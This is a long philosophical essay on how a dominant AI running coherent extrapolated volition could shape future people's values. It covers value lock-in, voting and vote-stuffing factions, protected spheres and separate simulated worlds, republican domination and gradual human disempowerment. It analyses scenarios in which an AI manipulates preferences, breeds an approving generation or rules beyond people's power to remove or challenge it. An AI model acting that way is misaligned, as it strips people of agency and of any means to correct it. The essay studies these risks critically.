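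The AI would also have more foresight, but that alone doesn't seem to be the problem. Suppose a couple know that if they move inland for the father's job, their daughter will become a farmer. Few people would say the couple had chosen her career unless that was why they moved. A dominant AI would nearly always know such things, so what matters is whether it uses that knowledge to select what people will value.

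Some irreversible influences are unobjectionable. A child can't undo having learned her first language, but her parents don't wrong her by speaking it to her. Children usually limit their parents' power by growing up, arguing with them and outliving them, but a child born under a dominant AI will never become its equal or outlive it.

Parents raise their children for different things, so a child raised for tennis will meet people who can tell her what she missed. A single AI could guide every child according to the same plan, leaving nobody to make that comparison. All parents shape their children, so shaping a child needn't be wrong, but it doesn't follow that one agent may shape every child for the same purpose.

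### When the AI chooses who will approve

At twenty, a girl born after the AI's goal was fixed is glad that it has that goal, and so are 99% of her generation. Their approval may be weak evidence that the founders chose well, because an AI that influences who will exist can bring about a generation that approves of its goal. Yudkowsky designed CEV to respond to regret, and wrote that "if we scream, the rules change", but a generation without regrets would not trigger that change.

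Some invented numbers show how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose that before hearing from the girl's generation, a visitor thinks the AI's goal is as likely to be bad as good. Suppose also that if nobody had selected the generation, there would be a 90% chance that most of them approved of a good goal and a 30% chance that most of them approved of a bad one. Their approval would then raise the visitor's confidence that the goal was good from 50% to 75%. If the AI can find a generation that will approve whether the goal is good or bad, their approval leaves the visitor's confidence at 50%.

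Carlsmith says one way a creator could go wrong is by making people who are unhappy that they exist or unhappy with the values they were given. A considerate AI would try to avoid this, so it would favour creating people who would approve of its choices, even if it weren't trying to deceive anyone.

Existing technology gives some idea of how easily preferences change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research suggesting that people form many of their preferences by interacting with their surroundings, including AI systems. In one experiment, changing the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users shifted the emotions they expressed. In other studies, recommendation systems made people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied, and AI tools improved individuals' creative work while reducing its variety.

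These studies mostly concern people who already had preferences, and a shift in mood or viewing habits is very different from a change in basic values. Children may be easier to influence. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that making a choice changes people's preferences most when those preferences are initially weak or uncertain. They also cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's argument that conditions early in life shape people's core values, and that a society's values change as new generations replace old ones. A dominant AI could control those early conditions for everyone.

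One of the tests that Kanwal and Tran propose for an AI is whether a person, judging by the preferences they end up with, would be content with how things went. They combine it with other limits, including limits on manipulation, because without them an AI could pass by changing someone's preferences until they liked whatever had happened. Researchers could at least compare an adult's final preferences with their earlier ones, but someone born after the AI's goal was fixed would have no earlier preferences to compare.

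A stricter standard, which Kanwal and Tran attribute to Carroll and colleagues, allows an AI to act only if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might come to hold. They warn that this standard would often recommend doing nothing. Even doing nothing affects which people will be born and what they will want.

### A veto for the past

If later approval is weak evidence, the founders might want to inspect the future themselves and reject it if it appals them. Yudkowsky asked, "should the past have a veto over the future?" He imagined Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended. Other people would be horrified that federal law had imposed on every state the view that black people were people, which only a few white people had once held. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial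 marriage, and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that.

Yudkowsky thought that something about even the best future was guaranteed to horrify people today, because things would get better. One deliberately shocking possibility he offered was that everyone would be uploaded whether they liked it or not. That example also shows why the founders might want a veto. Their horror could be prejudice, like the abolitionists' horror of interracial marriage, but it could also be a response to something terrible that later people had learned to accept.

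Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is meant to tell these apart by extrapolating the founders' views. If someone had run it in 1800, the founders would have included the people then enslaved, so it might have rejected slavery without waiting for a later generation. But some moral changes may depend on people growing up in a different world. If so, even the founders' extrapolated selves might never reach the later view, and their veto would block it.

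Yudkowsky expected a bill of rights from CEV's successor. If it bound every later system, it would be a veto of this kind. What humanity wanted in the first moments would then govern the distant future, because people would rather destroy themselves than let certain things happen.

Such rights could protect the girl from her own contemporaries as well as from the AI, but they could also make a mistake permanent. Americans drafting permanent rights in 1800, for example, might well have included a right to keep slaves as property. If the drafters had a 70% chance of getting each of ten rights correct, independently of the others, the chance that all ten were correct would be under 3%. Even at 99% each, the chance of at least one permanent error would be nearly 10%.

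### How long a goal could last

Humans have never been able to bind their descendants for long. Rulers die, heirs disagree with them, and rebels or foreign rivals overturn what they built. An AI wouldn't age or need an heir. It could store many exact copies of its goal, compare them and repair any that changed.

Researchers call this possibility *lock-in*. Carlsmith cites Holden Karnofsky's 2021 discussion of "societies that are stable for billions of years" and a more detailed 2022 study by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. Carlsmith finds something like this picture worryingly plausible, though far from guaranteed. Nobody can test it on anything that has existed. A design such as CEV might also replace its own goal quite early.

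The AI's goal would matter even if it lasted far less than billions of years. At 25 years to a generation, 10,000 years would cover 400 generations, and a million years would cover 40,000.

### Letting values form without the AI

One remedy is for the AI to leave later people's values alone. It could cure diseases and prevent famines, but it would never influence who is born or how they grow up in order to shape their values. This would restore some of the chance that Habermas thought important. It would also make the girl's approval more informative, since nobody would have selected her for it.

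The AI's other actions would still affect people's values, as a cure for ageing surely would. Other people would also keep trying to influence the next generation. Carlsmith notes that if someone declines to shape future people's values, natural forces and other agents will shape them instead. Natural forces can't oppress anyone the way a ruler can, but he sees no reason to trust them in principle, since they also produced smallpox and parasitic wasps.

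Suppose a sect raises a million children who have never heard of the outside world. The AI can either let the sect decide what they will value or intervene and steer them itself. Habermas's exception for evils that everyone would reject doesn't resolve this, because the sect's members don't reject this upbringing.

Even if nobody steered the girl, the AI's goal would still come from people who lived before her. She might grow up with values of her own and find that they had no effect on that goal.

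### Ninety billion new voters

The AI could give her some influence by extrapolating humanity's values again every 25 years or so, including those of everyone born since the last round. Bill Hibbard favoured something similar in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005). He objected to computing a "final" volition in advance and preferred continuing interaction between the AI and humanity, because history suggests that progress has no end. CEV is less final than he thought, since it can replace itself, but it doesn't guarantee another round that includes people born later.

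The builders would have to decide when someone born later starts to count. Yudkowsky warned that extrapolating a six-month-old baby entirely from its own mind might turn it into something no longer recognisably human. The idea that babies should grow into human adults comes from genes and parents and isn't yet in the baby's mind. He suggested that humanity might require young minds to reach a certain stage before they decided how to develop further. But whoever raised them until then would have years to influence their votes.

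A larger problem is that people can create voters. Suppose there are 10 billion founders, and 1% of them belong to a faction that wants to turn every planet into a monastery. Between rounds, the faction makes 90 billion people who want the same thing. They might be copies of uploaded minds, or children that the faction designed and raised for the purpose. At the next round, there are 100 billion voters. Although no one has changed their mind, the faction's share of the vote has risen from 1% to 90.1%, and the other founders' share has fallen from 99% to 9.9%.

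The faction could win a majority with far fewer. If all its members, old and new, could copy themselves once a year, it would outnumber everyone else after seven years. A single person who started copying himself would need 34 years.

CEV's emphasis on coherence wouldn't prevent this, because a faction that designed its own successors could make their wishes strong, settled and consistent.

If the AI refused to count the newcomers, it would exclude real people who had done nothing wrong. Most of them wouldn't belong to any faction, and the girl would lose her say along with the monks. The AI could instead make founders share their votes with the people they create. The faction would then keep its 1%, and each member would have about 1/900 of a vote. This would remove the reward for creating voters, but it would make a person's influence depend on their ancestry. Someone from a large family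 would count for less than an only child, and the faction's descendants would have almost no influence even if they came to hate monasteries.

Another possibility is to count identical minds as one voter until they become different enough. That might work for exact copies made the day before a vote, but it wouldn't work for 90 billion people who differed in every way except their love of monasteries. If the AI gave them less weight because they agreed, it would also penalise people who independently reached the same sensible conclusion.

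A limit on how many people anyone may create, or a ban on creating them to win votes, would deal with the faction more directly. Somebody would have to enforce either rule, and the AI is the obvious candidate. But the AI can also affect who will exist. If it acts to preserve its present goal, it has the same incentive as the faction, so the ban would have to apply to the AI too.

### Rules that later people can change

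Repeating the extrapolation to include people born after the AI's goal is fixed would give them representation, but they still wouldn't decide anything. They would have more agency if they could vote to change the AI's rules. They could then repeal a right that the founders had got wrong, even if the founders' extrapolated selves would have kept it.

That power could also remove the rights that protect her. The usual safeguard is to require a large majority, but the monastic faction has 90.1% of the votes and could meet even a nine-tenths threshold. Its members could then abolish voting, and nobody born afterwards could reverse the decision.

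Some rules would therefore have to be permanent. One could forbid creating people in order to win votes, and another could forbid any generation to remove the next one's power of revision. These rules would bind later generations as firmly as Yudkowsky's imagined bill of rights, and the founders might word them badly. But they would leave later people free to decide about monasteries, property and marriage, which the founders are more likely to misjudge. Requiring major changes to pass two votes, thirty years apart, would let some of the people born after the first vote take part in the second.

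Voting and repeated extrapolation both depend on limits to what the AI may do between rounds. If it can choose who will be born and how they will grow up, it can produce a generation that is entitled to change the AI's goal but doesn't want to. The girl's vote could then be free and properly counted, yet still be the one the AI had planned before she was born. Leaving people's values alone isn't enough by itself, because the goal could stay fixed whatever they came to want.

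## Rules, boundaries and separate worlds that limit the AI

If future people can't change the AI's goal, it matters a great deal how much of their lives that goal determines. An AI that only protects a town from disasters leaves a girl who lives there more to decide than one that plans her career, even if neither AI took her wishes into account. Some proposals give people a *protected sphere*, a range of matters or a share of resources that the AI leaves under their control. The mildest proposal limits the AI to a few background rules, and the most drastic gives each person a separate world.

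### A few rules that work like nature

Yudkowsky imagined background rules for a "Nice Place to Live" that would work like laws of nature rather than legal regulations and would not control the details of people's lives. Under nature's present rules, people age, weaken, lose brain cells and die, and he wanted roughly the opposite. He also wanted people to be able to learn all the rules in a reasonable time and use them to predict and change their world.

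Suppose the AI adds one rule to the harbour town, that nobody drowns. Anyone whose lungs begin to fill rises to the surface. If the woman who restores boats seals a hull badly, the boat still sinks and the customer still wants his money back. The AI has removed one terrible outcome, but the success of her business still depends on how well she works.

Yudkowsky explained the appeal of such rules in *Free to Optimize* (2009). He had once thought it absurd for courts to follow old decisions when later judges know more, but he changed his mind when he learned the usual justification, that people need to predict what courts will do before they can sign contracts and make plans. The law doesn't have to make the world perfect if it gives people a predictable setting in which to improve their own lives. He thought an AI might help in a similar way. Because gravity doesn't adapt to anyone's needs,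 people don't pray to it for exceptions, as they do to gods, but learn how it works and build aeroplanes.

Help that does adapt can make people's efforts pointless. In an example from the same essay, an AI predicts that someone will earn $999,750, wants them to have at least $1,000,000, and hands them $250. They seem to have earned nearly all of it themselves. But if they had done nothing, the AI would have handed them the whole million. This table compares that AI with two that give everyone a fixed sum:

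| Earned by the person's own work | Total if the AI tops them up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI always gives $250 | Total if the AI always gives $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $250 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,250 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

An AI that tops people up to $1 million and an AI that always gives $250 would both give $250 to someone who earns $999,750. But the person's work affects their total only under the second AI, because the first would have brought them to $1 million however little they earned. An AI that always gives $1 million helps far more than the one that tops people up and interferes less, because each dollar the person earns adds a dollar to their total.

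The essay adds that the AI might have given the flat million because it wanted this person to end up with exactly $1,999,750. A commenter suggested asking what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less, and whether the difference in the outcome would have matched the difference in effort. This test would detect an AI that adjusts its gift to hit a target, but not one that foresees how everyone will behave under every possible set of rules, picks the set that leads to the future it prefers, and never interferes again. To rule this out, the AI would have to choose rules on general grounds, such as preventing drowning, without using its predictions of what particular people would do under them.

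Commenters also doubted that good rules could be simple. To prevent drowning, the AI has to decide who counts as a person, whether the rule covers someone who wants to die at sea, and how to raise a man trapped under a hull. A rule that requires so many judgements may need a mind to apply it, and people would be living under that mind again. One reply was that people can often predict a judge's decisions, even though the reasoning is very complicated, because they think in similar ways. That helps in ordinary cases, but in difficult ones people would have to predict an AI that doesn't think as they do.

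Reliable help may also weaken people. Yudkowsky compared the situation to that of a child with a hundred-million-dollar trust fund, who can still work but has little need to. If the AI never lets anyone drown, fewer people may learn to sail well. The AI could hide this rule and let people think the sea was dangerous, but many people want to direct their own lives, not merely believe that they do.

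Background rules leave people free to trade, argue, fall in love and compete, but also to hurt each other in any way the rules allow. A rule against drowning doesn't stop a father from teaching his daughter that all outsiders are demons, and no rule as simple as gravity could separate strictness from cruelty. Protecting her would take either a more complicated rule or somebody to judge, and if the AI is the judge, it is again deciding how a family should live.

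### Boundaries that the AI may not cross

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, described a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment. His examples include a cell membrane, skin, the fence around a family's yard, a computer firewall and a national border. Outsiders can recognise such a boundary too, because it doesn't exist only in the opinion of whoever is inside it. He thought that whether AI causes human extinction depends heavily on whether boundaries like those of the body and mind hold.

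A dominant AI could treat these boundaries as limits on itself and ask permission before crossing them. Since the kitchen would belong to the woman, the AI wouldn't need to work out what she would want there after a thousand years of reflection.

Critch was mainly interested in what boundaries do for bargaining. A fallback for failed talks is only worth something if the other side can't spoil it, and for many people that fallback is their home. Boundaries that protect homes would help with the parliament of delegates. Suppose that failed talks sent everyone home instead of leading to a lottery, and that an undisturbed home was worth 0.5 to each of the 99% who aren't fanatics, on the scale where heaven is worth 1. They would refuse any deal worth less than 0.5. The man who insists on punishing heretics would hate this fallback, but he couldn't veto everyone else's future by refusing to bargain,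 because everyone would then go home, including him.

Boundaries of this kind are much less useful against manipulation. When the AI arranged for the woman's friend to visit and for the brochure to arrive while she was tired, it didn't touch her or enter her house. A boundary around her mind might rule this out, but everything she sees and hears crosses that boundary. As a commenter on Critch's post noted, boundaries typically need holes to be useful, so somebody has to decide what may come through. A letter from the shipyard seems fine, but not if the AI tested ten thousand versions of it on a model of her mind, so the rule would have to cover how the AI made or chose the letter.

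Boundaries overlap once they protect more than bodies. A container port built in a bay wouldn't cross a nearby resident's fence, but if her boundary included the bay, it would overlap with everyone else's. Existing fences and borders also favour some people over others. If the AI enforced the ones it found on its first day, a landowner would control a large area and his tenant hardly any.

If an AI may not cross the boundary around a family, it can't help a child whose father beats her. The AI could instead recognise a boundary around each child and enter the house to defend it. But parents cross a baby's boundary whenever they wash or vaccinate the baby, so the AI would again need somebody's theory of well-being to decide which crossings count as care.

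### A separate world for each person

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, proposed that people share a world only if they want to. He divided aligning an AI with humanity into learning each person's values, combining those values, and building an AI that acts on the result. He thought it was probably impossible to combine them without sacrificing some people's interests, so he would skip that step and give each person a simulated universe that adjusts to their own extrapolated volition. People could live there as uploads, or keep their bodies while robots looked after them. A superintelligence would run the physical world and divide resources among the universes.

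A person could be a king or a slave in their universe, choose any level of danger, and undo actions they regretted. Two people could share a universe if they accepted values that satisfied both, and either could choose a "divorce". Yampolskiy also expected that if the AI running one universe failed, the damage would stay inside that universe.

In her own universe, the woman could have a harbour that no stranger could turn into a port, and her empowerment there might be enormous. But a universe that keeps adjusting to its owner is nearly the opposite of one whose rules work like gravity. If her boats always sell because the AI knows she would like them to, her skill no longer explains her success. She could avoid this by choosing a universe whose rules never adapt to her, provided she knew she had the choice.

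She might not know that she was in a simulation. Yampolskiy thought it would probably be desirable for people to forget, so that they wouldn't feel that nothing outside their own minds was real. He also accepted that the other people in a universe might be characters with no inner life. The woman would then believe that she had taught apprentices and comforted a friend when nobody had learned anything or felt comforted. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky pointed out that people have wishes about the world as well as about their own experiences. Someone may want a love affair with another conscious being, and a convincing puppet doesn't fulfil that wish even if they never find out.

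Yampolskiy claimed that his approach was strictly better for everyone except those who want other people's values to be served less well. This overlooks people who want something from others without wishing them harm. A woman whose neighbours all leave for universes of their own loses her town, although nobody has wronged her. Yudkowsky once wanted to rule out even the smallest effect on a person without their consent, but he came to think that this would destroy much of human nature, including parts that are not cruel.

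Separate worlds also need protection from one another. *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) suggests a similar scheme that would use people's extrapolated volitions to give each of them a separate utopia. A few common rules would forbid unwanted torture and using a utopia as a weapon, and would require any mind created inside a utopia to consent enthusiastically to its creation.

In the discussion of the proposal, Cederborg described how a clever AI could obey these rules while defeating their purpose. In the example, Bob wishes nobody harm, but he believes an ethical AI must punish heretics, and Steve is a heretic. The AI building Bob's utopia designs a mind that Steve might have become in other circumstances. This mind thinks it has a duty to exist, so it consents. It then suffers horribly from causes inside itself, so nobody is torturing it. Steve considers it a version of himself, and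 the AI can make any number of copies.

Roko suggested preventing Bob's AI from knowing that Steve exists. Cederborg replied that someone would then have to delete every memory of Steve, including conversations about him, and that a clever AI might still find him from the traces he left. Another suggestion would let anyone stop a computation by giving up as many resources as it uses. But ten people with modest needs could then give up nine tenths of their resources and leave nine neighbours with nothing.

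A stricter rule could stop people from creating minds at all. In *everything is okay*, which imagines a utopia run by an AI called Elua, people can't start families in the ordinary way. They can have substitutes, such as merging versions of their minds into a new one that states its preferences and then agrees to become childlike. A reader asked whether Elua would make people who really wanted families go without, and the answer was yes, if no substitute could satisfy them. The ban protects children from being born into someone else's fantasy, but it also takes away a decision that many people would consider among their most important. To enforce the ban, the AI has to look inside every world.

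Another difficulty is people who can't easily say what they want, such as the people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease whom Yudkowsky mentioned. An AI that based such a person's world only on their own volition might find no wish for what most other people would call rescue. If the AI consulted relatives or used a general standard of health, the world would no longer be based only on that person's volition.

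### Starting separately or starting together

When Yudkowsky designed CEV, he considered giving everyone their own wish, which he thought might be a good final arrangement but not a good first one. If the AI starts with humanity's combined volition, that volition can later choose to let people live by their individual volitions. If the AI starts with individual volitions, nobody can later redesign the rules for how people's worlds interact, so the programmers have to get those rules right on the first attempt. He called this a "one-way hatch" and said he would start with individual volitions if the change were possible only in the other direction.

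Yudkowsky made this argument partly in reply to Christian Rovner, who was uncomfortable that CEV could coerce people and objected that libertarianism doesn't impose anything on anyone. He answered that choosing libertarianism for all of humanity would also be an imposition.

Separate worlds would be hard to reunite. They could merge if everyone agreed, but even if each of eight billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about 1 in 3,000. Those who agreed could still build a shared world among themselves, but they would need unanimity to change the rules that bind everybody. These rules include how much each world receives, who counts as a person, and what protection created minds have, and the programmers could easily get them wrong. Letting a nine-tenths majority amend the rules would make it possible to correct mistakes, but some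 protections would still have to be permanent, as they would if later generations could vote on changes.

The claim that people could move from a collective arrangement to an individual one is weaker, because they could do so only if the combined volition favoured it. If a majority disenfranchised the minority, as Yudkowsky thought possible, the minority could never get worlds of their own, so a collective start can also lead to outcomes that people can't reverse. A collective start leaves more futures possible, but people in the minority don't get to choose among them.

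How cautious a collective start is therefore depends on what a person expects of the majority. Someone who expects to agree with most people on reflection has reason to keep the rules open to correction, but someone who fears what the majority may want has reason to prefer a permanent guarantee, even if it contains mistakes that nobody can fix.

### How large a sphere needs to be

A protected sphere could be as small as a house or as large as a galaxy. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers a future in which AIs care slightly about humanity but take almost everything for themselves. *Permanent disempowerment* means that humanity survives, perhaps comfortably, with a small share of resources that it can never increase.

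The post argues that people's lives could still be very good. Farmers make animals suffer for profit, but a superintelligent AI would have no use for people, so it would lack that reason to mistreat them. Its technology would be so advanced that supporting people would take only some matter and energy. It could also avoid solving too many of their problems, so that they still had challenges.

About 4 billion galaxies are within reach, according to the post, which credits the figure to Armstrong and Sandberg (2013). If each has 100 billion stars, an AI that left humanity a single star would give up one part in 4 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Yet if eight billion people divided the sun's output equally, each would have more than 2,000 times the energy the whole world uses today. If humanity kept all the galaxies and divided them equally, each living person would have half a galaxy.

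A small share could be enough for agency as most people now exercise it. To make decisions about her work, her friends and where to live, the woman needs a town and other towns she could move to. People regard her as having agency today even though she can't control distant galaxies. A thousand extra stars would add very little to the kinds of decision she and her neighbours ranked highest.

A small reserve may be too little for what she could become. A given amount of matter can do only so much computation, so people with a small share could never grow to the level of the strongest AIs. They and their civilisations also couldn't survive as long, because their reserve would run out sooner in the very distant future, when the stars have burned out and resources are low everywhere. These limits mean little to someone who wants eighty good years by the sea, but they could matter more than anything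 in the town to someone who hopes to live for a million years and keep learning.

Later generations would reach the limit sooner if the population grew. At 1% a year, it would double about every 70 years. One star could supply today's average energy use per person through about 44 doublings, or roughly 3,000 years. All 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> stars would allow only about 68 more doublings, or less than 5,000 further years, even if people could reach them instantly. No share is large enough for endless growth, so people would eventually have to limit births or live on less, and a larger share would mainly give them more time to decide how.

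If the people alive at the start (the founders) divided the galaxies among themselves, anyone born later would own only what somebody chose to give them. The AI could reserve part of the total for people not yet born, or take something back from the founders whenever a child was born. The founders' holdings would then be smaller or less secure, but people born later wouldn't depend on the founders' generosity.

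Commenters on the post questioned whether AIs that cared so little would leave people anything. One thought the balance very fragile, because slightly less concern for humanity would lead to extinction and slightly more would lead to real power-sharing. Another compared the sunlight Earth needs to a couple of dollars of a billionaire's wealth, and said that a billionaire doesn't give strangers money just because he can easily spare it. Others replied that people do spend something on endangered species and historical objects, and that a similar fraction of the AIs' resources would be enough. But the AIs would also decide what to preserve, and they might consider it sufficient to keep a scan of the woman's brain in storage, where it couldn't make any decisions.

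*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* concludes that humanity should not rush to build such AIs. If people waited even 1,000 years, they might keep far more than a tiny share of the reachable universe, and the delay would be very short compared with how long its resources will last. The post acknowledges the main counterargument, that AI might greatly extend the lives of people alive now. Most of the harm from waiting would fall on them, while nearly everyone who benefited would be born later.

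## Whether people are free under a ruler they cannot remove

Suppose humanity keeps a generous share of the universe, and the AI hasn't interfered with anyone in the harbour town for fifty years. The council sets its own mooring fees, and the woman restores whichever boats she likes. But the AI could still take over the town tomorrow, and nobody could stop it. Whether the townspeople are free depends on whether freedom means that nobody interferes with you or that nobody has the power to.

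### A slave with a kind master

The second view belongs to *republicanism*, a tradition in political philosophy that runs from ancient Rome to present-day writers such as Philip Pettit. Its standard example is a slave whose master is kind and mostly leaves him alone. Republicans consider this slave unfree because his master can still whip him whenever he likes. If freedom were just a lack of interference, the slave would be fairly free, and he would become freer as he learned to please his master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that this is odd, because the slave's life improves but his master has as much power over him as before.

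They call this *domination*. By Pettit's definition, one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applied this definition to social media and advertising algorithms. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compared being dominated to having a doorkeeper. Even if every door is open, you go through only because the doorkeeper lets you, since he can shut any of them at his discretion.

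By this standard, the townspeople are unfree however much the AI leaves them to decide for themselves. Joseph Priestley made a similar complaint in 1769 about Britain's lightly governed American colonies, arguing that a power that could make the colonists pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

Critics object that non-domination is just an obscure name for being secure against interference. If they are right, the likelihood of interference is what matters, and a dominant AI might be much safer than a human master. If a kind master has a 1% chance each year of turning cruel, his slave faces a risk of nearly 40% over fifty years. If the AI's yearly chance is one in a million, the townspeople's risk is 0.005% over the same period, but 63% over a million years.

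Pettit answers that someone can be secure because their master is kind or because the master has lost his power, but only the loss of power makes him less of a master. This difference can matter even if the risk is the same. Hamilton notes that a slave will probably fit his actions to his master's interests, so the master controls him without doing anything. The townspeople might likewise drop a plan for a new pier because they guess that the AI would dislike it.

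They would have no reason to do this if they knew that the AI had no such dislikes. They would still make every decision with its permission, which some people would find intolerable and others would hardly think about. The republican argument identifies a real loss, but it doesn't show that avoiding this loss is worth giving up the AI's protection.

### Who holds the keys

Someone can have power over another person without dominating them. In another of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her a drink, but he is following her instructions, and she can end the arrangement by giving notice. Pettit thinks a state can hold power over its citizens in roughly the same way, if they share equally in controlling how it uses that power.

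An AI guided by extrapolated volition resembles Bob in that its actions depend on what people want. But Andrea gave Bob the keys, whereas the AI would be like a Bob who took them without asking because he had read her diaries and concluded that she would want him to. He would return them when he judged that she would, on reflection, want them back. Even if he understood her perfectly, she would have no control over him, because nothing she said would oblige him to hand over the keys.

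Other republicans hold that power doesn't dominate people if effective rules that everyone knows reliably constrain it. Background rules as simple as gravity would meet part of this test, since everyone could learn them. But the constraint must also survive changes in circumstances, and if the AI follows its rules only because of its goal, the constraint lasts only as long as that goal does. Meeting the test also wouldn't guarantee agency, because a community could use well-known rules to regulate its members' lives in such detail that they have almost nothing left to choose.

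Even if humanity as a whole controlled the AI, a majority could still use it against the woman. *The Limits of Popular Control over Government* argues that popular control can't prevent an ordinary government from dominating its citizens. If so, no state fully meets Pettit's standard, and a dominant AI's failure to meet it is less remarkable. The AI would still do worse than most states, because citizens can sometimes emigrate, strike or vote a government out.

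### An AI with no will of its own

A defender of CEV can reply that the AI isn't a master. For Pettit, only another agent's control makes a choice unfree. A storm that keeps the woman in harbour limits what she can do, but it doesn't dominate her. If the AI has no wishes except those it took from people, it has no will of its own to impose on them.

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, defended automated decisions in government partly on such grounds. As Hamilton summarises their argument, algorithms have no will or intentions, remove the need for officials to use their discretion, and aren't biased by hunger, pride or mood. Someone applying for a permit, for example, wouldn't have to win an official's favour.

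Sparks and Jayaram added the condition that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials. This lets customers challenge the algorithm's decisions and keeps it from simply passing on its creators' will. Customers can keep challenging the algorithm while it is in use, but people would have no control over an AI running CEV once it had started.

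A dominant AI would also change its methods if people resisted, which makes it much less like the weather than a loan program is. People would have to deal with it as they deal with an agent, whether or not it had a mind.

A master might want only what his slave would want on reflection. But he still owns the slave, he decides what the slave would want, and nobody can make him reconsider. Anyone who thinks the kind master dominates his slave should think the same of this one, because in both cases only the master's character restrains him. Likewise, only its goal restrains the AI. A defender could point out that Pettit's definition requires the power to interfere *at will*, and that an AI with a fixed goal can't decide to do something else. But republicans count a master's slaves as unfree even if he is too gentle to decide to be cruel.

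The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned against the claim that such a master only carries out the slave's real will. He accepted that someone might coerce him for his own good, and that he might even benefit, but he rejected the further claim that "if it is my good, then I am not being coerced". An AI that kept the woman from sailing could make that claim by treating its action as an expression of her own volition. It would also have less reason to listen to her objections as it grew more confident in its model of her.

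### Disagreeing with the AI's reading

People would have some control over the AI if they could challenge its account of what they want. Yudkowsky opposed this. He thought that arguing with your own extrapolated volition was silly and harmful, because you would be "rationalizing counterarguments against a good answer". He wrote that imaginary gods argue with people and demand their allegiance, but people need a CEV that will "shut up and help".

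He listed several reasons why he might disagree with CEV. He might have missed some considerations, his own volition might differ from humanity's, or he might be an ornery person who would find fault with anything. The extrapolation might also be wrong, or a different initial dynamic might have worked out differently. Silence makes sense if he is merely ornery, but if the extrapolation is wrong, its answer isn't good and silence makes the mistake harder to find.

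Suppose the AI stops the town from dredging its harbour. It may have foreseen a flood, or it may have overestimated how much people care about the birds on the mudflats. If it gives no reason, the fishermen can't tell which, so they don't know what to dispute. The AI could disclose a little without becoming an oracle. For example, it could say that it expects dredging to flood the lower streets within ten years, and engineers could check that prediction. The townspeople would still have to decide for themselves how much birds matter compared with boats, so they would go on inventing their own philosophies, as Yudkowsky wanted.

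Disclosure helps only if people can understand what the AI discloses. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, distinguished reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools might reveal hidden reasoning. If people can't follow the reasoning at all, they have to judge the AI by its results, as legislators judge a central bank partly by inflation. But a far more capable AI could influence the measures people judged it by, and might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it.

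Rost also argued that safeguards that normally back one another up would weaken together. A central bank may explain its decisions poorly, but legislators can still question its leaders and replace them. Understanding a superintelligent AI's reasons, questioning it and penalising it would all require people who could evaluate what it had done. Rost found these failures even when assuming that the AI was trying to fulfil its mandate.

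The result depends on Rost's assumption that the AI's abilities far exceed those of any human institution. An AI might instead dominate mainly by controlling the world's factories and weapons, while reasoning in ways that people could follow. People could then find and prove its mistakes, but they would be no more able to make it change course.

### Losing the ability to decide

People can also lose agency without anyone dominating them. In *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) argued that freedom requires both the absence of domination and enough autonomy and agency. They thought algorithmic systems could threaten either condition.

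Suppose the woman starts asking the AI which timber to use, because it is always right. Later she asks it which apprentice to hire, whether to forgive her sister, and how to spend her Sundays. Nobody pressures her, and she could stop at any time. But after thirty years she has had little practice in making her own decisions, and she would be lost if the AI stopped answering. By contrast, the people on a remote island that the AI has no use for are good at deciding when to plant, because they live with the results. Yet the AI dominates them, because it could overrun them whenever it liked.

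A commenter on *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* suggested that some parts of free will, such as controlling short-term urges, may be skills, and that people who defer to an AI may never develop them. The commenter expected this to be the main way a superintelligence would undermine free will. The author replied that the post was about a different claim, that humans naturally become unnecessary for arranging their own influence. In the author's view, the decisions people make in their hypothetical histories are enough to guide them towards greater abilities.

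That may preserve the woman's influence, because in some of those histories she never had an adviser and learned to judge for herself. It helps the actual woman only if the AI uses those histories to change how she lives now. Until then, she still has the habits she formed over thirty years of deferring.

These habits could delay CEV's switch to direct voting, which has to wait until people choose wisely. The loss may also grow with each generation. If each one passes on 90% of its skill in deciding without help, less than half will be left after seven. The AI could slow this by declining to answer some questions, as a teacher declines to do a pupil's exercises. But the woman wants the answer, so the AI would build up her agency by overruling one of her decisions.

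### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how whole societies might lose influence without any AI seizing power. Governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need people's participation. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers, so people can pressure both by withholding what they provide. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions can manage without people and have less reason to serve them. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies may come to neglect its citizens, as some oil-funded states do.

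Losses in one area can lead to losses in others. Companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to influence the law, and the new laws may favour still more automation. People might keep the right to vote while the pressures that make governments respect election results weaken.

One reply is that people would keep their influence if AIs served them faithfully. People could own shares in the automated companies, and their AI advisers could warn them if they were losing influence. But a warning is useful only if people can act on it. A company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't, and no adviser can solve that problem for a single client. Competitors would have to agree on limits, and somebody would have to enforce them.

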